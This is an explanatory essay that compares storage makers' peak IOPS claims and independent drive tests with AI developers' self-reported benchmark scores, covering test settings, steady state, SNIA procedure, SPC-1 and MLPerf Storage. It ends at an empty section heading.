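# Storage makers' peak IOPS figures and independent tests as a model for checking AI developers' benchmark scores

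## What IOPS figures and AI benchmark scores have in common

Storage drive makers and AI developers both publish measurements of their own products. A drive maker states a drive's speed in input/output operations per second (IOPS), the number of reads and writes the drive completes each second. An AI developer reports a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. In both industries, the seller usually runs the test and chooses its settings, and outsiders who measure the same product often get a different number.

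In 2010 the memory maker G.Skill sold the Phoenix Pro, a solid-state drive with a stated speed of "up to 50,000 IOPS". A German test site measured about 25,000 IOPS for reads and 15,000 for writes. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and reported that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar computer games that a model must work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the same day, 99.9% and 62.7%.

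The details of the tests do not support the first impression that, in each case, a seller exaggerated and an outsider corrected the figure. Those details matter to anyone who hopes to learn from storage how to check AI developers.

### What an IOPS figure leaves open

An IOPS figure counts read and write operations, which can differ in size and access pattern. Block size is the amount of data that one read or write moves, often 4 kilobytes (KB). Access is sequential when requests go to neighbouring locations in order, as when someone copies a film, and random when they go to scattered locations, as when many people query a database. Queue depth is the number of requests waiting or in progress at once during a test. Response time, or latency, is the time the drive takes to complete one request.

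Block size alone can change an IOPS figure more than twentyfold. SNIA's *Fundamentals of Storage Performance Benchmarking* (2015), a tutorial from the storage industry's association, explains that a drive's data rate equals its IOPS times the block size. G.Skill gave the Phoenix Pro a top write speed of 275 megabytes per second, which is only about 2,100 IOPS in blocks of 128KB. The advertised 50,000 IOPS, in blocks of 4KB, amount to a lower data rate of about 205 megabytes per second.

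A longer queue also raises the figure, because the drive can take the waiting requests in a better order and work on several in parallel. But it increases latency, as the storage blogger Louwrentius notes. The average number of requests in progress equals the IOPS times the average response time, so at 50,000 IOPS and a queue depth of 32, each request takes 0.64 milliseconds on average. A program that waits for each write to finish before sending the next would reach 50,000 IOPS only if every write took 0.02 milliseconds. A buyer who knows the IOPS but neither the workload nor the response time therefore cannot tell how the drive will perform with their programs. The drive also writes fastest in its fresh-out-of-box state, when it is new or fully erased, and slows until it reaches steady state, where its speed no longer drifts.

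G.Skill did state its settings. *G.Skill Phoenix Pro 60GB SSD* (Durland, 2010) reproduces the company's specification, which gives 50,000 IOPS for "aligned" 4KB random writes at a queue depth of 32. G.Skill made no such claim for reads, so the German site's figure of 25,000 IOPS for reads doesn't contradict the specification.

The write figure is a fairer target, and it depended heavily on the writes being "aligned". Sandhu (2010), in *G.Skill Phoenix Pro 120GB SSD review*, tested the drive with Iometer, a program that generates storage requests and counts how many the drive completes. Under Iometer's default, which lets a write start at any multiple of 512 bytes, the drive reached 18,428 IOPS. When Sandhu made every write start at a multiple of 4KB, as modern file systems do, it reached 51,008. This is probably because a 4KB write that starts anywhere else straddles two of the drive's 4KB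 units, and the drive has to handle both. The two results differ by a factor of almost 2.8, even though the tester, drive and program were the same, and the higher one confirmed the maker's figure.

Other reviewers measured lower figures. Tom's Hardware recorded 31,500 IOPS on 4KB random writes. Butler (2010), in *G.Skill Phoenix Pro Review*, kept only three requests outstanding and measured 68 megabytes per second, roughly 17,000 IOPS, with an average response time of 0.14 milliseconds. Butler chose three requests to imitate heavy multitasking, which suggests that a queue of 32 was far longer than a home user would produce.

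Since 2010, reviewers have continued to find it hard to reach a product's peak specification, the highest figure its maker publishes under settings the maker chooses. KitGuru (2021) measured at most 328,795 random-write IOPS on a drive with an official maximum of 1,000,000.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

In AI testing, the model is the trained program that produces the answers. A checkpoint is one saved version of the model, which may differ from the version sold under the same name. The harness is the software that gives the model tasks and tools, then collects and grades its answers. Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much computation the model may use before it answers. A self-reported score comes from the model's developer, and an outside score comes from anyone else. A matched pair is a self-reported score and an outside score for the same model on the same benchmark.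 A re-run is a repeat of the same benchmark on the same model, by either the developer or an outsider.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses that produced Astra's two scores. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

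Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at the low setting and, oddly, 35.2% with no reasoning effort. In the adapter, its score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Knowing the effort setting but not the harness would therefore give little idea of the score.

ARC Prize ran the model in both harnesses, so the difference of 37 percentage points was not caused by a change of tester. Much like Sandhu, ARC Prize could reproduce the seller's number under one set of conditions but got a far lower one under another.

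ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter to find out how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other can mislead. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the news site TNW, pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness and that TNW's own earlier coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. With the standard harness used for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

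OpenAI disclosed its choice of harness in a footnote and stated below its tables that its scores are the maximum at any effort level. These notes did not show how the two choices affected the score, so somebody had to run the model in the other harness to find out.

### The argument from storage to AI

The case for treating storage as a model runs as follows.

1. Drive makers choose the settings under which they measure their published figures.
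2. Buyers cannot see how much those settings raise the figures.
3. Outside testers measured the drives again under common settings and exposed the gap.
4. AI developers also choose their settings, and buyers cannot see the effect of these either. Outside testers could therefore do for AI what they did for storage.

The first steps of the analogy are sound, because IOPS figures and AI benchmark scores both depend on how the test is run. Toshiba (2014), itself a drive maker, warned customers that test conditions vary between vendors and usually appear in footnotes. It listed queue depths from 1 to 64 and test areas from 8 gigabytes to the whole drive, and concluded that nobody can compare drives accurately from datasheets alone. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) gives a small example from AI. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test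 across 57 subjects, after prompting the model to reason in steps. The other models in the comparison were not prompted this way, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% without the prompt.

Nobody seems to have published this argument with storage as the precedent. Published proposals for outside testing of AI cite other precedents, such as car crash tests and financial audits. Storage is an attractive precedent because a disputed IOPS figure, like a benchmark score, is a single number that changes with the test settings. But applying the storage example to AI depends on premises that may not hold.

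**AI developers' scores may usually lie much closer to independent results than storage makers' figures do.** Reviewers of the Phoenix Pro measured anything from about a third of the advertised write speed to slightly more than all of it. The research institute Epoch AI compared its own results with the published scores of eight models, each from a different developer, on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The published score was at most 2.8 points above Epoch's, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But Epoch's results had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so a developer could have gained a few points from its settings undetected. For an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch measured 55% on the same test, while the developer, Anthropic, had reported 65%. Epoch attributed the difference to settings. If such large gaps are rare in AI, outside testing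 is mostly useful for finding them.

**Outsiders may be unable to repeat the test.** Anyone could buy a Phoenix Pro, and Butler's Iometer runs took two minutes each, but ARC Prize's run of Astra in the standard harness at the highest effort cost $26,098. Perhaps a greater difficulty is that the version the developer tested may not be on sale. In December 2024 OpenAI reported more than 25% for its model o3 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and in April 2025 Epoch AI measured around 10% for the public release. The higher score probably came from a version that used more computing power than the public one, according to a news report that BusinessGhana carried, although OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's. After the Astra launch, OpenAI raised a cybersecurity score for GPT-5.6 Sol from 5.5% to 11.5%, and TNW reported that the new figure reflected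 a reasoning level that Sol's customers cannot buy. Some benchmarks are never released. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked in OpenAI's documentation for details of its internal hallucination benchmark and could not find even the number of test items.

There is also some reason to doubt the "common settings" of the third step. Toshiba called Iometer the de facto standard for comparing solid-state drives, but warned in the same passage that different versions give different results. The blogger mrb complained that reviewers did not say whether their test program wrote random or constant data, which left readers unable to interpret the numbers. Some drives compress what they write, so constant data raise the figure. Outside testers of storage still did useful work, but they did not all use the same method.

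There is even less agreement on how to evaluate AI. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document that followed in July, excludes tests of AI agents because they raise further questions, such as how to design the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is such a test, and the design of that software accounted for the difference between the 62.7% and 99.9% scores.

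**The test may not measure what buyers want.** G.Skill sold the Phoenix and the Phoenix Pro with the same type of controller, the chip that manages the flash memory, but artificially limited the plain Phoenix to 20,000 IOPS and allowed the Pro 50,000. Yet TechPowerUp's *G.SKILL Phoenix Pro 240 GB SSD Review* found the Pro only about 3–4% ahead of other drives with SandForce controllers, averaged over real-life tests. TweakTown's *G.Skill Phoenix Pro 120GB High 4K IOPS Solid State Drive* (2010) reported no real-world gain from the high-IOPS programming, only better results in a couple of synthetic benchmarks. The advertised figure was accurate under its stated settings but of little use to most buyers. The reviewers discovered this by running different tests, since repeating the 4KB write test, however carefully, would only have confirmed the figure.

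People in the storage industry know well that a benchmark may not match real workloads. Smith (2024), in *Throughput, IOPs, and Latency Q&A*, advises users to pick the benchmark closest to the application they expect to run. Lockwood, a critic of storage benchmarks, objects to one test in IO500, a ranking of large storage systems. The test writes data 47,008 bytes at a time, so Lockwood argues that it rewards systems for being good at something no real workload does.

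Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, is an added danger with AI. A model that has memorised the answers will score well no matter who runs the test. An uncontaminated benchmark can also mislead buyers. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 55 points more than its predecessor in the same harness. On the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, OpenAI listed the two models at 61.2 and 60.9. Which comparison should guide a purchase depends on what the buyer will use the model for, and re-running either test cannot settle that.

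## How a drive maker reaches its IOPS figure, and why used drives fall short of it

A hard disk writes about as fast after heavy use as it did when new, but a solid-state drive may not. Kim (2013), in *SSD Performance*, measured a hard disk at 350 random writes per second when new and 340 in steady state. In the same test, a solid-state drive for home computers fell from 56,986 to 3,147. Kim, whose company Calypso Systems tests storage, notes that an advertiser may claim the new drive's speed. The drive did reach that speed, but it couldn't sustain it because of flash memory, the type of chip in which it stores data.

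### Why flash drives slow down

Flash memory holds data in pages, often of 4KB or 8KB, and groups hundreds of pages into a block. A drive can write a single page but can erase only a whole block, and it has to erase a page's block before it can write to that page again. So when a user changes a file, the drive writes the new version to an empty page, notes the new location in an internal table and marks the old page as outdated.

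This is quick as long as there are empty pages, and on a new drive every page is empty. With use, outdated pages pile up and the drive runs short of erased blocks, so it has to begin garbage collection. It picks a block, copies the pages that still hold current data into another block, and erases the first.

The copying slows the drive down. Suppose a block has 100 pages, of which 80 are current and 20 outdated. The drive must copy the 80 current pages to gain room for 20 new ones, so it writes 100 pages for every 20 that the user sends. The ratio of pages written to pages sent, called write amplification, is 5 here. At a ratio of 2, the drive writes an extra 4KB for every 4KB from the user (Allison, George and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Efficient Flash Caches with Emerging NVMe Flexible Data Placement SSDs*).

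Write amplification depends heavily on spare capacity, the flash that a maker builds in but does not offer to the user. Haas, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SSD-iq*, take the example of a drive with 10% to spare. If it picked blocks at random, about 10% of the pages in each would be outdated, and write amplification would be 10. By always picking the block with the most outdated pages, it can raise that share to about 20% and bring write amplification down to 5. For random writes spread evenly over a drive that picks its blocks this way, a rough formula is:

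write amplification ≈ 1 ÷ (2 × spare share of capacity)

Haas and colleagues found values from 1.9 to 6.5 on nine data-centre drives under such writes. One of the drives, made by Intel, counts how much it writes to its own flash. During hours of random writing, it wrote to flash at roughly the 1,900 megabytes per second that Intel advertises for sequential writes. But it wrote about 3.5 megabytes internally for each megabyte it received, so it accepted the test program's data at little more than a quarter of that speed.

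Reads can slow down too. A read normally takes about 0.08 milliseconds, while erasing a block takes several milliseconds. A read that arrives at a chip during an erase may have to wait for the erase to finish, although some drives can interrupt it.

### From fresh to steady state

In the fresh-out-of-box state, a drive has no garbage to collect, so it only has to handle the user's reads and writes. Kim estimates that this state usually lasts until the user has written about twice the drive's capacity, or 200 gigabytes on a 100-gigabyte drive. Installing the operating system and programs counts toward that total.

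The drive then enters the transition state, in which its speed falls. On some drives the speed drops suddenly when garbage collection begins, and on others it falls in steps or along a gentle slope. The speed levels out in steady state, when garbage collection frees pages about as fast as new writes fill them. *Understanding SSD Performance Using the SNIA SSS Performance Test Specification* (Ho, Kim and colleagues, 2012) says that most transitions last some hours of continuous writing, which is very short compared with a drive's service life, and therefore treats steady state as the best guide to long-term use.

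When Haas and colleagues started random writes on an erased drive, its speed took more than four hours to settle, and by then they had overwritten the drive more than six times. Filling the drive from end to end beforehand cut this to less than an hour. A test of a few minutes on a new drive shows only how fast the drive is when fresh. *Toward a Better Understanding and Evaluation of Tree Structures on Flash SSDs* (2020) gives an example with RocksDB, a program that stores data for other software. In the first 15 minutes, the drive's data rate was more than three times what it could sustain later.

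A drive has no single steady state that fits every use, however long the test runs. Tom's Hardware's *2011 Flash Memory Summit Recap* pointed out that small random writes may settle at one speed and large sequential writes at another, and that the drive's workload over previous weeks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues showed how strongly earlier writes can affect speed by writing to two drives in large sequential blocks, then in small random ones, then in large sequential ones again. One drive began at 250 megabytes per second, dropped to 5 just after the random writes, and recovered to 250. The other began at 120, slipped to 60, and was down to 10 after the random writes. It did not rise above 20 for the rest of the test.

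A tester can also reset a drive by accident. When a user deletes a file, many operating systems send a command called TRIM, which lets the drive treat the file's pages as free. Tkachenko (2010), in *On Benchmarks on SSD*, warns that a test program that creates its files at the start and deletes them at the end may return the drive to its fresh state. A single run may also pass through all three states, in which case its average doesn't represent the drive's performance in any one of them.

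### The settings that raise the figure

Makers of consumer drives don't normally wait for steady state. Ramseyer, in *Legacy Storage Benchmarking Methodology*, writes that companies base their specifications on out-of-box performance, and that most measure random IOPS with Iometer, 4KB blocks and a queue depth of 32. The settings raise the figure further. The effect of the queue follows from the earlier relation between requests in progress, IOPS and response time:

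IOPS = queue depth ÷ average response time

Samsung (2017) rated its 850 PRO, a drive for desktop and laptop computers, at up to 100,000 random-read IOPS at a queue depth of 32. Each request therefore took 32 ÷ 100,000 seconds, or 0.32 milliseconds. At a queue depth of 1, the rating was 10,000 IOPS, or 0.1 milliseconds per request. Each request took more than three times as long with the longer queue, but the drive completed ten times as many per second.

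Both figures are true, and a desktop user mostly sees the lower one. For writes at a queue depth of 1, Samsung gave 36,000 IOPS, or about 0.03 milliseconds per write. These writes are faster than reads, despite how much work they cause, because drives commonly hold incoming data in a small, fast memory and report the write as finished before the flash has stored it.

A tester can also lengthen the queue by running several threads, each with its own queue. Samsung measured the 850 PRO's top figures at a queue depth of 32. For the 960 PRO, Samsung (2016) added a setting of four threads at that depth, and for the later 980 PRO it used sixteen, for a total of 512 requests in progress. The 980 PRO's headline read figure was 1,000,000 IOPS, ten times that of the 850 PRO. With one request at a time, the rating rose only from 10,000 to 22,000 IOPS. Buyers who compared the headline figures would have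 expected a far bigger improvement than most of them would notice.

Small blocks raise the figure too, as they did for the Phoenix Pro. Makers tend to quote IOPS for small blocks and megabytes per second for large ones, and a drive cannot deliver both peaks at once.

A read-only test avoids garbage collection almost entirely. Kim measured a 32-gigabyte drive in steady state at 52,793 IOPS for reads and 838 for writes. With a mix of 65% reads and 35% writes, which Kim considers typical of many workloads, the drive reached 1,318 IOPS, about 2.5% of its read-only figure.

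On drives that compress data as they write it, write IOPS depend on how compressible the data is. The SSD Review's *Kingston SSDNow E50 Enterprise SSD Review (240GB)* recorded more than 57,000 write IOPS with repeating data and about 2,000 with random data. Many files, such as films and photographs, are already compressed, so the lower figure is the better guide for them.

Leaving most of the drive empty also raises the IOPS figure. Pages that the user has never filled serve as extra spare capacity, so garbage collection takes less work. *Modelling and Managing SSD Write-amplification* (Dayan, Bouganim and Bonnet, 2015) describes how both makers and application designers trade capacity for performance. Haas and colleagues compared two Micron models, a 960-gigabyte one sold for "read-intensive" use and an 800-gigabyte one sold for "mixed" use. With the same amount of data on each, the two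 had identical write amplification. When full, the smaller model reached 160,000 random-write IOPS and the larger one 94,000. They concluded that a buyer could get similar performance from the larger model by leaving some of it unused.

A maker can do the same by confining a test to a small area of the drive. Kim writes that makers often inflate the IOPS they advertise by limiting the test to 8 gigabytes and leaving part of the drive unfilled beforehand. One 256-gigabyte drive in Kim's results showed no drop, with 60,090 IOPS when fresh and 60,302 in steady state. Kim attributes this very high figure to a limited test area and the write cache, a faster memory that takes in data before the flash does.

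Many consumer drives also have a much larger cache made of flash. These drives normally store three or four bits in each memory cell, which is slow. As Tom's Hardware's *Samsung 9100 Pro SSD Review* explains, they first write incoming data to cells set aside to hold a single bit each, which is faster. When this cache is full, write speed can fall sharply, and it can fall further if the drive has to move old data out of the cache while new data keeps arriving. A test that ends before the cache fills won't show either slowdown.

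### A drive from 2025

Samsung's 9100 PRO shows the combined effect of these choices. Samsung (2025) rates the 2-terabyte version at up to 1,850,000 random-read IOPS and the 4-terabyte version at up to 2,200,000. KitGuru's *Samsung 9100 Pro 2TB Gen 5 SSD Review* used four threads and queue depths from 1 to 32, and did not come close to the rating. StorageReview's *Samsung 9100 Pro SSD Review* exceeded the rating using sixteen threads at a queue depth of 32, with the test confined to 10 gigabytes.

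| Capacity | Tester | Threads | Queue depth | Random-read IOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2TB | Samsung | 32 | 256 | 1,850,000 |
| 2TB | KitGuru (its peak) | 4 | 16 | 500,907 |
| 4TB | Samsung | 32 | 256 | 2,200,000 |
| 4TB | StorageReview | 16 | 32 | 2,734,000 |

KitGuru measured 27% of the rating and StorageReview 124%. The comparison is imperfect because they tested drives of different capacities on different computers, but the nearly fivefold difference most likely comes from how they loaded the drives. KitGuru's result had stopped rising by the end of its test, slipping from 500,907 IOPS to 497,589 when the queue depth doubled from 16 to 32. Something had reached its limit, and StorageReview's higher result suggests that it wasn't the flash.

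A buyer would have trouble working out Samsung's settings. The data sheet gives a queue depth of 256 with 32 threads. If each thread has its own queue of 256, that makes 8,192 requests in progress, and at 1,850,000 IOPS each request would take about 4.4 milliseconds. The specification table in Samsung's launch announcement labels the same figures "QD32", and StorageReview's specification table does too. The data sheet also omits a figure for a single request at a time, which the sheets for Samsung's older drives include.

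KitGuru's other results are more useful to someone with a desktop computer. With a mix of 70% reads and 30% writes, one thread and a queue depth of 1, KitGuru measured 28,971 IOPS, less than 2% of the headline read figure. KitGuru did not think badly of the drive, which had the fastest reads in the comparison at queue depths of 1, 2 and 4, where most everyday use takes place. It was the slowest at 32, so a buyer who ranked the drives by their long-queue results would have put it last.

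The write rating of 2,600,000 IOPS has a further condition. Samsung states in a footnote that it measured writes with its flash cache active and that the cache works only up to a certain amount of data. The 4-terabyte version has a 442-gigabyte cache, which would fill in about 42 seconds when writing 4KB blocks at the rated speed. This limit matters to someone copying a large video archive but hardly to someone saving documents.

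### How far drives fall

When an outside tester gets less than the maker's figure, the figure may be false, or it may be true only under settings that few buyers will ever use or in a state that does not last. To show that it is false, a tester has to copy the maker's settings, start with an erased drive and still fall short. KitGuru did not do this with the 9100 PRO, so its result is not evidence that Samsung was dishonest. Most of the known gap between makers' figures and outside tests of storage comes from unusual settings and short-lived states.

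A test of Intel's X25-E, a server drive, shows how briefly a drive's initial speed can last. In March 2010 the Xssist blog ran Iometer on the 64-gigabyte version for more than eight hours, with random 4KB requests, 70% of them reads, at a queue depth of 4. The drive started at around 10,000 IOPS. After eight minutes it dropped sharply to 4,000, then declined slowly, and from about the fiftieth minute it stayed between 3,000 and 4,000. The average response time rose from 0.4 milliseconds to more than 1 millisecond. The settings never changed, so the drive's own condition must account for the fall.

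Intel disclosed this weakness in its data sheet, which gave 35,000 IOPS for random reads but only 3,300 for random writes. The drop in performance also depends on the test. *The SSD Workload Performance Analysis*, from Tom's Hardware, tested the 32-gigabyte version under a series of different workloads and found no substantial drop in its handling of small requests.

Jan Peter Berns (2019) reported larger falls in *The key to Interpreting SSD Performance Numbers*, presented at the Flash Memory Summit, an industry conference, that August. He ran a short benchmark, CrystalDiskMark, on each drive, wrote to the drive continuously for 72 hours, and ran the benchmark again. His table gives the second result as a percentage of the first, along with the longest time any request took during the 72 hours.

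| Drive | Write IOPS left after 72 hours | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|
| Hy. 1 | 59.4% | 0.15 seconds |
| Hy. 2 | 34.2% | 0.17 seconds |
| Device 1 | 1.0% | 4 seconds |
| Device 2 | 38.8% | 0.7 seconds |
| Device 3 | 13.9% | 2.8 seconds |
| Device 4 | 38.0% | 14 seconds |
| Device 5 | 18.7% | 4.8 seconds |

Berns was not neutral, since the slides promote a monitoring tool from Hyperstone, which makes flash drive controllers, and "Hy. 1" and "Hy. 2" are evidently Hyperstone's own products. Berns did not name the other five, so nobody can repeat the comparison or check whether the selection was fair. The percentages also compare each drive only with itself, so a drive that starts slow can keep a high share of its speed and still be slower than another that has lost most of its speed. Few home users write to a drive for three days without a break, although some industrial equipment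 does.

The general picture is still believable, partly because the table shows two of the unnamed drives keeping more of their IOPS than Hyperstone's Hy. 2 did. Kim's earlier measurements cover a similar range. Three business drives kept between 40% and 55% of their fresh write IOPS, and two of the consumer drives kept about 5%. However, Kim tested those two with the write cache switched off, which departs from SNIA's procedure for consumer drives, so they would probably do better in a home computer.

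Some makers' figures hold for used drives as well as new ones. Haas and colleagues erased each of their nine data-centre drives, filled it completely and then measured it in steady state. If the makers had quoted speeds for new drives, the results should have fallen far short. Instead, seven of the nine beat their rating for random writes, by between 1% and 20%, and a Western Digital drive fell 4% short. These makers may quote sustained speeds because buyers run the drives around the clock and would soon notice a figure that held only for the first hour.

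The ninth was storage that Amazon rents out as part of a cloud server. It reached 146,000 random-write IOPS, against an advertised 220,000. Of the advertised figures in these cases, this one comes closest to being false, though the storage may reach 220,000 when fresh.

A maker can also state its IOPS correctly but leave out how long the slowest writes take. Micron's 7450 PRO beat its IOPS rating by about a tenth, and Micron gives its write response time as 0.015 milliseconds. When Haas and colleagues ran the drive at only a quarter of its rated write speed, the average write took 0.010 milliseconds, better than Micron's figure. But one write in a thousand took 10.8 milliseconds or longer, roughly a thousand times the average. For a database that must wait for each write before confirming a payment, those slow writes could matter more than the IOPS figure.

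## How outsiders test storage, and where makers stopped taking part

A drive's condition, its queue, the data it writes and the area under test can each change an IOPS figure severalfold. The storage industry has responded with a written procedure, SNIA's *Solid State Storage (SSS) Performance Test Specification (PTS)* (2020), which fixes some of these conditions and requires testers to disclose the rest. SNIA's members include drive makers, so the makers helped shape the rules for measuring their own products. The rules are still strict, and a tester who follows them has to run a drive for hours before recording a result.

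### The SNIA procedure

The IOPS test has five steps.

1. Purge the drive with an erase command, which returns it to something like its fresh-out-of-box state.
2. Precondition it by writing twice its capacity in sequential blocks of 128KB.
3. Run the workload in rounds. Each round covers eight block sizes, from 0.5KB to 1,024KB, and seven mixes of reads and writes. That makes 56 combinations, at one minute each.
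4. Check whether the last five rounds meet the criterion for steady state. If the drive has not settled after 25 rounds, the tester may carry on or stop, but has to disclose that it did not settle.
5. Report the average of the last five rounds for each combination, along with the settings, the drive's firmware and the test computer.

The purge gives every drive the same starting point. The tester must not pause between the second and third steps, because a drive can recover while it is idle. A round takes 56 minutes, so even a drive that settles at once needs 4 hours and 40 minutes of testing after preconditioning.

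The steady-state criterion has two conditions, and the last five rounds must meet both:

highest result − lowest result ≤ 20% of the average

rise or fall of the best-fit straight line across the five rounds ≤ 10% of the average

Suppose two drives produce these results, which are invented, for 4KB random writes:

| Round | Drive A (IOPS) | Drive B (IOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,600 | 10,800 |
| 2 | 10,800 | 10,400 |
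| 3 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,400 | 9,600 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,200 |

The two columns contain the same five numbers in a different order, so both drives average 10,000 IOPS with a spread of 1,600, or 16% of the average, and meet the first condition. The best-fit line for Drive A rises by 40 IOPS a round, or 160 from the first round to the fifth, which is 1.6% of the average, so Drive A passes. The line for Drive B falls by 400 a round, or 1,600 in all, which is 16%. Drive B is still slowing down, so its tester has to run a sixth round and then check rounds two to six.

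The criterion allows some drift. A drive that lost 2% of its speed every round would pass, although it would be 8% slower in the fifth round than in the first.

The tester applies both conditions to three workloads: 4KB random writes, a 64KB mix with 65% reads, and 1,024KB reads. Earlier versions for server drives tracked only the 4KB writes. SNIA added the others because some newer drives are optimised for 4KB random writes and can settle on those sooner than on other workloads.

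A separate test measures response times when the drive handles one request at a time. The tester runs 4KB random writes for 20 minutes and reports the average response time, the maximum, and the time within which the drive completed 99.999% of the writes. Such a test would expose the slow writes that Micron's specification for the 7450 PRO left out.

The procedure still leaves the tester some freedom. SNIA recommends four threads with a queue depth of 32 for server drives, and two threads with a queue depth of 16 for drives in home computers, but the tester may choose other values, so two people can follow the specification and publish different IOPS figures for the same drive. The procedure also produces a table of 56 averages, from which an advertiser can pick the highest. SNIA leaves certification out of the specification's scope, so it provides no one to check that a tester who cites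 the procedure followed it.

### Who runs the test

Anyone can buy a drive and put it through these steps. An array, a system of many drives that a company's servers share, is much harder to test independently, if only because one can cost more than a million dollars. Most outside evidence about arrays therefore depends on the maker's cooperation, so readers need to know how much control the maker kept.

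| Form of evidence | Who runs the test | Who sets the conditions | Who decides whether to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a test site | The site | The site | The site, unless a contract forbids it |
| Submission under published rules | Usually the maker | The benchmark's organisers | The maker |
| Commissioned test | A firm that the maker pays | The maker and the firm | Usually the maker |

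SPC-1 is the classic example of a benchmark to which makers submit results under published rules. The Storage Performance Council, a body of storage companies and universities, released it in 2001 to imitate the load a business server puts on its storage. The council's *SPC Benchmark 1 (SPC-1) Official Specification* (2020) provides for an auditor, a review by other members and a full disclosure report.

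These reports contain far more than a data sheet does. ExponTech's *SPC Benchmark 1 Full Disclosure Report* (2023) covers a 192-drive array that sustained 27.2 million IOPS for eight hours. The report names the outside auditor, lists the price of every part ($1.19 million in total after discounts), and gives the response time at several loads between 10% and 100% of the maximum. Nearly empty drives are faster, and readers can use the capacities in the report to work out how full these were. The data took up about 72% of the flash, counting the second copy that the system keeps of everything.

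ExponTech ran this test on its own product, but it did not write the rules alone, and an auditor checked the result. That makes the result very different from a peak specification, although the maker took part in producing both.

### The makers that left SPC-1

By November 2018, Huawei held five of the top six places in the SPC-1 ranking, according to The Register's *It's wall-to-wall Huawei* (2018). Its best array reached 7.0 million IOPS at $377 per thousand. NetApp, an American maker, came fifth with 2.4 million at $1,155 per thousand. Blocks and Files, a storage news site, later found that NetApp had fallen to tenth place and was the only American company in the top ten. Later still, it reported a top ten with no Western makers.

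StorageReview writes in its guide to AI storage, updated in October 2026, that American makers effectively abandoned SPC-1 around 2018 and that the benchmark is now semi-dormant. ExponTech's 2023 result is still the accepted record. A higher result of 30 million IOPS has been awaiting acceptance since February 2025.

The companies that left had a say in the rules, since Dell, HPE, IBM, NetApp and Pure Storage were all on the Storage Performance Council's membership list in August 2018. StorageNewsletter's *Top Ten Storage Subsystems According to SPC Benchmark* notes that makers have to pay for SPC tests, so cost may have been one reason they left. A likelier reason, though this is a guess, is that a company gains little from a ranking where a competitor is three times as fast at a third of the price per operation.

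Some makers that left SPC-1 still take part in other public benchmarks. SPECstorage, a set of tests from the non-profit organisation SPEC, measures how many jobs of a given type a storage system can support. NetApp entered it jointly with Microsoft in October 2025, according to SPEC (2025), and SPEC (2026) lists a Pure Storage result from February 2026. These results count jobs, so buyers cannot compare them with IOPS figures.

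Test sites can't easily supply the missing results. StorageReview reports that most makers of enterprise storage forbid customers by contract to publish benchmark results. It quotes no such clause, and it has an interest in the matter because it is a laboratory that wants access to arrays. It has also tested arrays from HPE and IBM, so some makers do give permission. Even so, a maker that can refuse permission has some control over which results the public sees.

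### MLPerf Storage

Audited or reviewed results are now most common in storage for AI. MLPerf Storage, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast a system can supply data to simulated AI chips. MLCommons' *MLPerf Storage* explains the main safeguards. Everyone in the Closed division uses the same fixed options so that results can be compared directly. A training result counts only if the simulated chips are busy at least 90% of the time, and the dataset must be too large for the test computers to hold much of it in memory.

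The third version of MLPerf Storage came out in September 2026. Nineteen organisations took part, eleven of them for the first time, according to the MLCommons announcement reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *MLCommons Releases New MLPerf Storage v3.0 Benchmark Results*. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports 143 results.

StorageReview calls these results "audited", while the announcement calls the benchmark "peer-reviewed". "Peer-reviewed" fits the rules better. MLPerf's general rules, as of 2024, require every company that submits a result to review at least one other company's entry. Reviewers can inspect all the code and can file objections. If the submitters cannot agree on an objection, they settle it by vote, and companies may vote on their own entries. The rules describe this as a "balance of interests", on the theory that competitors will keep one another honest. The schedule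 also includes a deadline for audit results, but competitors do much of the checking.

Competitors have the skill and motive to find a rival's tricks, but they have less reason to care about weaknesses they all share. The rules also let each company withdraw some or all of its results until a week before publication. Because the committee's discussions are confidential, the public may never learn which results a company withdrew.

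Many large companies don't take part in MLPerf Storage. StorageReview reports that Dell, NetApp and VAST Data have never entered. WEKA entered the first version and skipped the next two. DDN, Huawei and Hammerspace entered the second but not the third. StorageReview's guide says that taking part has become a sales requirement for companies that serve AI customers, but its own evidence makes this hard to believe, because VAST, WEKA and DDN win the largest contracts and none of them took part in 2026.

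StorageReview mentions engineering cycles and release dates among the ordinary reasons to skip a round, so a maker's absence doesn't show that its systems are slow. But a company that skips a round drops out of the comparison entirely. The 2026 version simulates a newer and more demanding chip, so nobody can compare its results with those from 2025.

### Huawei's 100 million IOPS

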